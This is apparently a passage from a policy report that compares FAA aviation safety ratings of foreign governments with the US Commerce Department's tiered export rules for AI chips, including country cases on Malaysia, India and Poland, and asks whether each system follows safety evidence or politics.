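ICAO runs its own audits of governments, which can be used to check the FAA's ratings. It publishes scores for how fully each country has implemented the standards. For the most serious failures, it issues a "significant safety concern", often called a red flag. This means that a government is allowing an immediate risk, such as flights by airlines it has not properly certified.

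Unlike the FAA's assessments, ICAO's audits also cover airports, air traffic services and accident investigation, and a country can fail one of the FAA's eight elements without getting an ICAO red flag. Mexico, for example, had no red flag when the FAA downgraded it, which is compatible with either side's account. A red flag shortly before or after a downgrade is more informative, because it shows that a second group of auditors also had serious concerns.

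**India.** ICAO raised significant safety concerns about India after an audit in December 2012, and the FAA began its review in September 2013. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014. The timing looked suspicious because American police had arrested an Indian diplomat in New York a few weeks earlier, after the review began, and caused a bitter dispute between the two governments.

ICAO had lifted those concerns in August 2013, five months before the downgrade, so its evidence does not entirely settle the matter. The main remaining problem for the FAA was a shortage of trained inspectors, and India was already hiring more. India's government could reasonably feel that a few more months would have been enough, but a plan to hire inspectors does not meet the FAA's rules. India regained Category 1 in 2015 after a reassessment and a follow-up visit.

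The FAA gave India more time in its next review. It audited India's regulator in October 2021, held consultations in April 2022, carried out further reviews that July and September, and confirmed the Category 1 rating in April 2023. India kept its rating throughout those 17 months, whereas Mexico had lost its rating three months after its review ended. India may have had smaller problems or fixed them faster. Without the two reports, an outsider cannot tell whether the FAA treated the countries equally.

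The FAA was back in India from 16 to 20 November 2026. IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026) says that Air India is the only Indian airline flying directly to the United States, so a downgrade would at first mainly hurt that one company. The Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that, according to an Indian official, the inspectors had finished and briefed India's regulator, but the FAA had not yet announced a result.

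ICAO issued a red flag for Thailand in June 2015 over how it certified airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. A commercial motive for the downgrade is unlikely, because Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States in October and American airlines had almost nothing to gain.

Thailand's return to Category 1 is harder to explain. ICAO lifted its red flag in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the country's rating until April 2025. Part of the reason may be that passing all eight elements takes more than correcting one grave failure. Also, no Thai airline was flying to the United States, so neither side had much reason to hurry. But a Thai airline that wanted to open a route in 2018 would have had to wait seven years for a reason mostly outside its control.

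Russia and Venezuela were both under US sanctions when the FAA downgraded them. The US government had already stopped direct flights to and from both countries, so the new ratings changed little in practice. For Russia, the FAA had a clear safety reason. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia let its airlines keep flying hundreds of leased foreign aircraft whose airworthiness certificates were no longer valid. The FAA downgraded Russia that April, and ICAO issued its own red flag in June.

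Venezuela's downgrade, in December 2019, is harder to judge. Seven months earlier, the Department of Transportation had suspended all flights between the US and Venezuela, citing safety and security. Venezuela's economic collapse makes a real failure of oversight plausible, but readers cannot tell from the rating alone what the FAA found.

Israel's case counts against the claim that the FAA uses its ratings to reward US allies. The FAA downgraded Israel in 2008 and did not restore its Category 1 rating until November 2012, after a review that October, as Claims Journal (2012) reported. In the meantime, Israeli airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not start new ones, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*.

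The 2025 list does not closely follow US alliances either. China and Vietnam are in Category 1, while most of the Eastern Caribbean governments in Category 2 have friendly relations with the United States. Russia's and Venezuela's ratings match American foreign policy, but two ratings out of 84 are weak evidence of a pattern, and ICAO supported one of the two.

This evidence rules out crude favoritism better than it rules out subtler influence. Even if inspectors apply the checklist honestly, a diplomatic dispute could affect how soon the FAA sends them, or how long it waits for a government to fix the problems they find. Too little is public about those decisions to tell whether this happens.

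### Whether downgrades improve oversight

The FAA credits IASA with "tangible improvements" in oversight around the world but gives no figures in its overview. The ratings seem at first to support this claim, since about two-thirds of authorities failed the early assessments and only 5 percent of entries on the 2025 list are in Category 2.

That comparison exaggerates the program's effect. The early figure covers the first countries the FAA assessed, while the 2025 list covers a different and larger group. The FAA has also removed countries with no recent connection to American aviation, so a country with a weak aviation authority would drop off the list without improving if its airlines gave up on serving the United States. In addition, ICAO started auditing every member in 1999, and many countries had their own reasons to modernize as air travel grew. Some of the improvement is probably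 real, but the two percentages cannot show how much of it IASA caused.

The individual cases are better evidence. India hired inspectors and Mexico changed its laws while trying to protect or regain Category 1. The FAA's critical elements call for both steps, and both countries' airlines had lucrative routes at stake. Bangladesh, by contrast, has been in Category 2 for more than a decade, although its national airline has long wanted to return to New York. The prospect of new flights was evidently not enough to make the government fix the problem quickly.

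None of this shows that downgrades prevent accidents. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that most countries have none in a given year, so fewer crashes after a downgrade could easily be due to chance. A convincing study would have to compare many downgraded countries with similar ones that kept their rating, over a long period, and account for flying having become safer almost everywhere. It would also have to separate the effect of better oversight from that of restricting flights by airlines the FAA did not trust.

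### Who checks the FAA

GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the program early on and mostly wanted it to be tougher. Its *Aviation Safety* (1992) called for more oversight of foreign carriers. In 1994 GAO still thought the FAA could do more, although it acknowledged that the agency was inspecting airlines with known problems more often. These reviews predate the two-category system and every case described above, so they can't be used to judge whether the FAA has treated countries consistently since then.

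The FAA has acknowledged weaknesses in its rating program. In 2000 it promised to review every rating at least once every two years. By 2024 it had concluded that a rating was "not reliable" after the first assessment unless the FAA and the foreign authority kept working together on safety. In September 2022 it changed the program's policy without first asking for public comment, and it suspended the change two years later after receiving questions about it. The 2013 policy applies until the FAA adopts a final replacement.

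Other governments can respond formally under the standard US air transport agreement, which lets either country request consultations about the other's safety standards and restrict the other's airlines if a problem is not corrected. Mexico could have used such an agreement to question the FAA's supervision of American airlines. But a country that depends on American visitors would hurt its own economy by restricting American flights, so the right is more useful to the United States than to most of its partners.

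ICAO audits the United States too. In July 2024 it sent 12 auditors from 10 countries for a two-week review, the first since 2007, according to AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure*. The review came amid concern about a shortage of American air traffic controllers and a series of near-collisions. An IASA team would not examine such problems in a foreign country, because the program does not cover air traffic control.

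## Do chip tiers work as a safety rating does, or do they follow politics?

ICAO can audit the United States because the country signed the same aviation treaty as the countries the FAA rates. No treaty sets out how governments should keep track of AI chips, and no international body checks whether they do. BIS therefore had to choose its own grounds for sorting countries, and it has changed them with each arrangement.

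The table compares the FAA's program with the three chip arrangements. The comparison is original, but most of the entries come from the agencies' rules and announcements.

| | IASA | January 2025 tiers | Gulf deals | November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rating | How well a government supervises its airlines | Measures against diversion, and whether firms would use AI in line with US and allied interests | Security promises, investment and help to the United States | Risk of diversion |
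| Standard | ICAO's eight elements | BIS's own, with no stated minimum | Whatever the two sides negotiate | BIS's own, undefined |
| Who inspects the government | FAA teams, usually on site | Nobody | Nobody, on the published terms | Nobody, as far as BIS has explained |
| What the public learns | The category | The list and two general reasons | Some of the terms | The list and one general reason |
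| How a country improves its position | It fixes the problems and passes a reassessment | No procedure for Tier 1, though assurances could double a quota | It negotiates | No published procedure |
| Exemptions for companies | Leasing a plane and crew from an approved airline | Small orders and approved data centers | Companies BIS has approved | Buyers with an American parent |
| Purpose | Safe flights to the United States, and notice to passengers | Security, foreign policy and US leadership in AI | Security, investment and sales of US technology | Keeping chips from China and other embargoed countries |

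### Standards, inspectors and findings

The FAA claims only a narrow authority over other governments. FAA (2018) bases IASA on the Chicago Convention and on air transport agreements between the United States and individual countries, and limits the agency's role to its duties as a US regulator. The FAA can judge Malaysia's aviation authority because Malaysian airlines fly to American airports or carry American airlines' codes, and it applies standards that Malaysia accepted by joining the convention. BIS has a broader reach, since one Malaysian company now needs BIS's permission to sell H100s to another, and Malaysia never agreed to the grounds for that requirement.

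The FAA also normally visits a country's aviation regulator before rating the country. None of the chip arrangements included a comparable visit to a government. Under the tiers, US officials could inspect an approved data center, and BIS mentioned the American export control officer in the UAE when it upgraded that country. But such officers mainly check particular buyers and shipments, which is closer to inspecting an airline than its regulator.

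The two agencies differ less in what they tell the public. The FAA publishes a country's category but keeps its report private, so passengers learn as little about Bangladesh's failings as chip buyers do about Thailand's. But the rated government is much better off under the FAA's system because it receives the findings in writing.

Mexico is going through this now, for the second time in five years. An FAA audit found 21 gaps in its oversight, and Mexico has until December to close them, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). Mexico stays in Category 1 while it works on them, and a final ruling is due in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). If it fails, its airlines could again lose the right to add flights to the United States. Brazil, by contrast, had three days between the announcement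 of the chip rule and the day it took effect, and BIS has not published anything that Brazil could correct.

BIS could have given Brazil's government its findings in confidence, as the FAA does, without warning buyers, who might have stocked up on chips. It could also have published the list first and the criteria for leaving it a month later.

The FAA normally leaves unexamined countries unrated until an airline applies to fly to the United States, while BIS put them in Tier 2 by default. Category 2 therefore means that the FAA found a failure, whereas Tier 2 could mean either that officials doubted a country's controls or that they had never looked at them.

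### Exempting a good company in a badly rated country

An airline in a Category 2 country is subject to the rating even if it is well run. When it downgraded Malaysia, the FAA (2019) stressed that it had assessed the aviation authority and "not any individual airline". The FAA relies heavily on the home authority's certificates and inspections, so if the authority is weak, the FAA has less evidence that any airline it oversees is safe.

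BIS can more easily make exceptions, because it can inspect a data center itself or require an outside assessment. The 2025 rule used this ability by letting companies outside Tier 1 qualify for more chips through better security. The 2026 exemption depends on ownership instead, so a Malaysian company with good guards and a complete inventory has to apply for a license, even though a carelessly guarded data center with an American parent company is exempt.

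The exemption for companies with American parents resembles aviation's leasing exception, since both rely on supervision from outside the rated country. But the FAA accepts planes and crews from properly supervised airlines in any Category 1 country, including France and Japan, while BIS accepts only American parents. A German company in Johor can't qualify through its own government's supervision, although Germany had been in Tier 1 less than two years earlier. The preference for American companies is hard to explain by diversion risk alone.

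### Malaysia in both systems

The FAA and BIS downgraded Malaysia almost exactly seven years apart. *The Restoration of Malaysia's Air Safety Rating to Category 1* (ICAO, 2022), a paper by the Malaysian government for a regional safety meeting in Bangkok, describes the aviation case. The comparison with the chip case is original to this report.

| Stage | Aviation | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Category 1 from 2003 | No license for most buyers, apart from the 2025 rule that BIS never enforced |
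| Assessment | April 2019: FAA visit, 58 findings | None announced |
| Chance to respond | July 2019: 25 findings closed, 33 still open | July 2025: press report of a draft US rule; Malaysia introduces its own export controls |
| Downgrade | 11 November 2019 | 19 November 2026 |
| Effect | Existing US flights continue, but no new ones | License for advanced AI chips, unless the buyer has an American parent |
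| Reforms afterwards | New directives, training and 198 more staff | Review of past reexports; request for importers' names |
| Second assessment | December 2021: 301 questions, 29 findings | None announced |
| Upgrade | 3 October 2022 | None so far |

Malaysia knew what it had to do to regain its aviation safety rating. Its aviation authority rewrote its directives to match ICAO's standards, wrote manuals for its inspectors and improved pay to attract and keep qualified people. When the FAA returned in December 2021, it found that none of the 33 earlier problems had come back, but it identified 29 others. It rechecked those over three days in July 2022. Malaysia finished its responses on 25 July and returned to Category 1 ten weeks later, after nearly 35 months in Category 2.

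This is Malaysia's own account, and a government has an incentive to describe its reforms as a success. The FAA (2022) confirms the upgrade and mentions "a thorough review" but gives no numbers. According to the Malaysian paper, the FAA accepted all the "corrective action plans", but this does not show that Malaysia had carried them all out by then.

The downgrade only partly explains Malaysia's reforms. Malaysia had already turned its aviation department into an independent authority in 2018, before the FAA's visit. Its airlines had few flights to the United States, and the pandemic would have kept them from adding any for much of the period, which makes the size of the response more striking. Perhaps the embarrassment mattered more than the lost routes, or perhaps Malaysia would have reformed its new authority anyway.

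In the chip case, Malaysia introduced controls in July 2025, before BIS listed it. BIS may have judged those controls inadequate, but if so, it has not publicly explained what was missing.

Public information is enough to assess Malaysia's chip controls against something like the FAA's eight elements. Malaysia has a basic law (the Strategic Trade Act), specific rules for AI chips, a ministry to run them, and a permit procedure. It would do badly on surveillance, because its trade minister told parliament in December 2026 that the government did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips. One failed element is enough for Category 2, so Malaysia would probably have failed a chip version of IASA as well.

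BIS may therefore have reached a defensible result about Malaysia. But inspectors using a checklist would have told the government in 2025 to start registering importers, instead of leaving the minister to discover the problem after the listing. They might also have found the same gap in Tier 1 countries. Nothing in BIS's published reasons suggests that it asked Germany or Japan whether they could name every company importing advanced chips.

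### What predicts a place in Tier 1

If politics decided the tiers, Tier 1 should closely match a list of America's friends. Yet only 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, were in Tier 1. The table, which leaves out the United States, compares NATO with three other groups, using this report's own counts. The last group is the "14 Eyes", an intelligence-sharing arrangement known from documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

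| Group | Members besides the United States | Of those, in Tier 1 | Tier 1 partners outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 31 | 12 | 6 |
| European Union | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Group A:5 and all four export control arrangements | 28 | 17 | 1 (Taiwan) |
| 14 Eyes | 13 | 13 | 5 (Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan) |

Alliances do not explain the tiers, even when those outside NATO are counted. Japan, South Korea and Australia have defense treaties with the United States and were in Tier 1, but the Philippines also has one and was in Tier 2. Ireland has no such treaty and was in Tier 1. EU membership fits even less well and cannot have been the basis for the tiers, because the rule split EU members between them.

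A role in the chip supply chain explains some Tier 1 members very well. Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need. New Zealand and Norway were also in Tier 1, but they have no comparable role. Malaysia has one but was left out of Tier 1. According to Fulcrum, it exported $6.8 billion of integrated circuits and parts to the United States in 2023, almost half of Southeast Asia's total. Such a role may have helped a country into Tier 1, but it was neither necessary nor enough.

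Membership in the four export control arrangements matches Tier 1 more closely, since only Taiwan was in Tier 1 without belonging to all four. But eleven other countries belonged to all four and were left out of Tier 1, so BIS must have applied another condition or judged those eleven individually.

BIS had a broader list of countries available. On 16 January 2025, three days after the AI Diffusion Rule came out, it published a companion rule meant to limit foundries to chip designers with a low risk of diversion. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that designers could qualify if they were in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and accepted reporting requirements. A Swiss or Polish designer could therefore meet the location test for trusted designers in the same week that a Swiss or Polish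 data center went into Tier 2.

The two lists do not strictly contradict each other, because chip designers have to be honest about what a chip can do, while data center operators have to keep track of tens of thousands of chips. But both lists concern diversion, and BIS did not explain why it trusted so many more countries for one purpose than for the other.

Known diversion does not explain the tiers well as a whole. It could explain the placement of Singapore and Malaysia, where investigators and reporters had reason to look for it, but not that of Iceland. It should also have counted against Taiwan, because Chinese companies had used front companies to have chips made there, the problem that led to the foundry rule. For most of the roughly 150 countries in Tier 2, BIS cited no diversion.

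The intelligence group fits best in one respect, since every member was in Tier 1. It would also explain New Zealand's place there, which the supply chain does not. The link is plausible because governments that exchange secrets have long trusted each other with sensitive things. But it is only a pattern, since BIS never mentioned the group, and one of the dozens of international groupings was likely to match a list of rich American partners quite closely.

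### Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore

Poland's exclusion from Tier 1 is the hardest to explain if the tiers rewarded loyalty. Poland belongs to NATO, the EU and all four export control arrangements, and in 2024 it spent a larger share of its economy on defense than any other NATO member. Officials might have worried about smuggling across its borders with Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, but Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both were in Tier 1.

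The rule put Spain in the top tier but not Portugal. Both are in NATO, the EU and the same export control arrangements, and there are no routine customs checks between them, so a smuggler could drive a server from Madrid to Lisbon. Treating Portugal as a greater diversion risk would require some evidence about Portuguese companies or officials, and BIS published none. The 14 Eyes intelligence-sharing group includes Spain but not Portugal, which is one reason to take seriously the explanation that the tiers follow a membership list of this kind.

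Switzerland's neutrality could have counted against it under BIS's second reason, which concerned shared security and foreign policy interests. The Swiss government refused to let Germany give Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition after Russia invaded. But Ireland is also militarily neutral. If neutrality counted against Switzerland, BIS must have had an offsetting reason to favor Ireland.

Israel's place in Tier 2 is evidence against simple favoritism, as was its FAA downgrade in 2008. Israel is one of America's closest partners, and Nvidia employs thousands of engineers there. BIS could have defended the decision on technical grounds, because Israel follows some rules of the export control arrangements without being a member. It could also have cited Israel's planned sale of radar aircraft to China, which Israel canceled in 2000 under American pressure. Oddly, though, BIS had exempted Israel from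 the country-based license requirement in 2023, and the 2025 rule reversed that without a published finding of any problem since then.

For Singapore, diversion is the most convincing explanation. In *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, Ang (2026) quotes the government's response to its listing in November 2026, which called the country "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law". Few people would dispute that description, but many chips can still change hands in a well-governed country, because a smuggler has much the same reasons as an honest trader to send goods through a port whose paperwork other countries trust.

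The 2026 list does not follow alliances either. Thailand and Brazil are both major non-NATO allies, a status that gives them some privileges in defense trade. There is most reason to suspect a political motive in Brazil's case, because in 2025 President Trump imposed a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. A large data center project for TikTok could also explain Brazil's treatment, and BIS has published nothing that favors either explanation.

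### Does political judgment discredit the rating?

Export control is foreign policy, openly and by law, and that is the best reply to the charge that the tiers are political. Few people would object to an arms embargo on that ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it issued the 2025 rule to protect national security and foreign policy interests, including American leadership in AI. Congress wanted such decisions to weigh a country's friendly ties and its conduct.

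By this argument, favoring an ally can be a fault in aviation safety ratings and a duty in chip export rules. The FAA says it uses its ratings to inform American travelers whether a foreign authority meets ICAO's standards. If it gave an ally a better category than it deserved, passengers would board planes relying on false information. BIS misleads nobody if it lets an ally buy more chips than a neutral country with identical customs checks, as long as it is open about the reason.

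IASA also involves diplomacy. According to the FAA, it conducts all IASA activity "under diplomatic consultations through the Department of State". American foreign policy has also affected how the agency announces its results. In May 2019 the FAA (2019) announced that "the Republic of Costa Rica" did not comply with ICAO's standards. Seven months later, when the US no longer recognized Nicolás Maduro as president, the FAA (2019) announced that "the Venezuelan regime" did not comply. This difference shows that politics affected the wording of the announcements, but it is not evidence that politics affected the inspectors' findings, since they had the same eight elements to apply in both cases.

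The foreign policy reply works best for the UAE, whose upgrade in July 2026 was the most openly political of these decisions and the one BIS explained most fully. BIS cited the country's export controls, but also its help in a military campaign and its investments in the United States. A critic can object to exchanging chips for investment, but cannot say that BIS claimed to have judged the UAE on its export controls alone.

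It works less well for Tier 1, because half of BIS's justification was a factual claim about measures against diversion, which officials could check. The other half was openly political, but it is hard to see how Poland failed that test and Ireland passed it, so the placements may be poor even as political judgments.

The reply hardly helps to defend the 2026 list. BIS gave only one ground for that list, diversion risk, which is a factual claim about how chips move. It did not claim that Malaysia or Brazil had acted against American interests. The list is worded more like a safety rating than the tiers were, so it is fair to ask for what a safety rating needs: a definition of the risk and some evidence that these five countries exceed it.

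The rule's authorship adds to the doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury's role is not suspicious in itself, since it enforces financial sanctions and knows a good deal about front companies, but BIS employs the specialists who review chip exports. According to the FAA, the office that supervises its flight standards runs the rating program, so anyone who doubts a rating at least knows whose technical judgment to question.

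In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made some chip sales to China possible, and ten months later it listed five other countries because chips might be diverted to places such as China. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to control how many chips China gets and on what terms, since a smuggled H200 escapes the 25 percent tariff, the laboratory test and the cap on quantity. But some of those terms have little to do with security. The notice in the Federal Register, for example, requires that production for China not use up foundry capacity needed for American customers. A Malaysian company could fairly ask how much of its own license requirement serves security rather than a bargain between other parties.

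BIS has good reason to keep evidence of smuggling secret, because it may come from informants or an ongoing investigation, and publishing it could warn the suspects. The FAA rarely faces this problem, because an aviation authority with too few inspectors is not hiding the shortage as a smuggler hides servers. But this doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret. BIS could announce, without revealing any evidence, that it will consider removing a country that registers importers, admits American inspectors and prosecutes illegal resale.

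BIS noted in January 2025 that the US Export Control Reform Act requires the agency's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Foreign companies can do little to enforce this requirement because Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual court review.

Whether Washington should set clear criteria for leaving the list depends partly on what it wants from the list. Vague criteria give American negotiators more to bargain with, because a government that does not know what it must do to leave may offer more than it has to. Singapore has already offered to help check how companies use the chips. But vague criteria also make it harder for a trade minister to persuade colleagues to pay for customs officers and a new register, because Malaysia introduced controls in 2025 and BIS listed it anyway.
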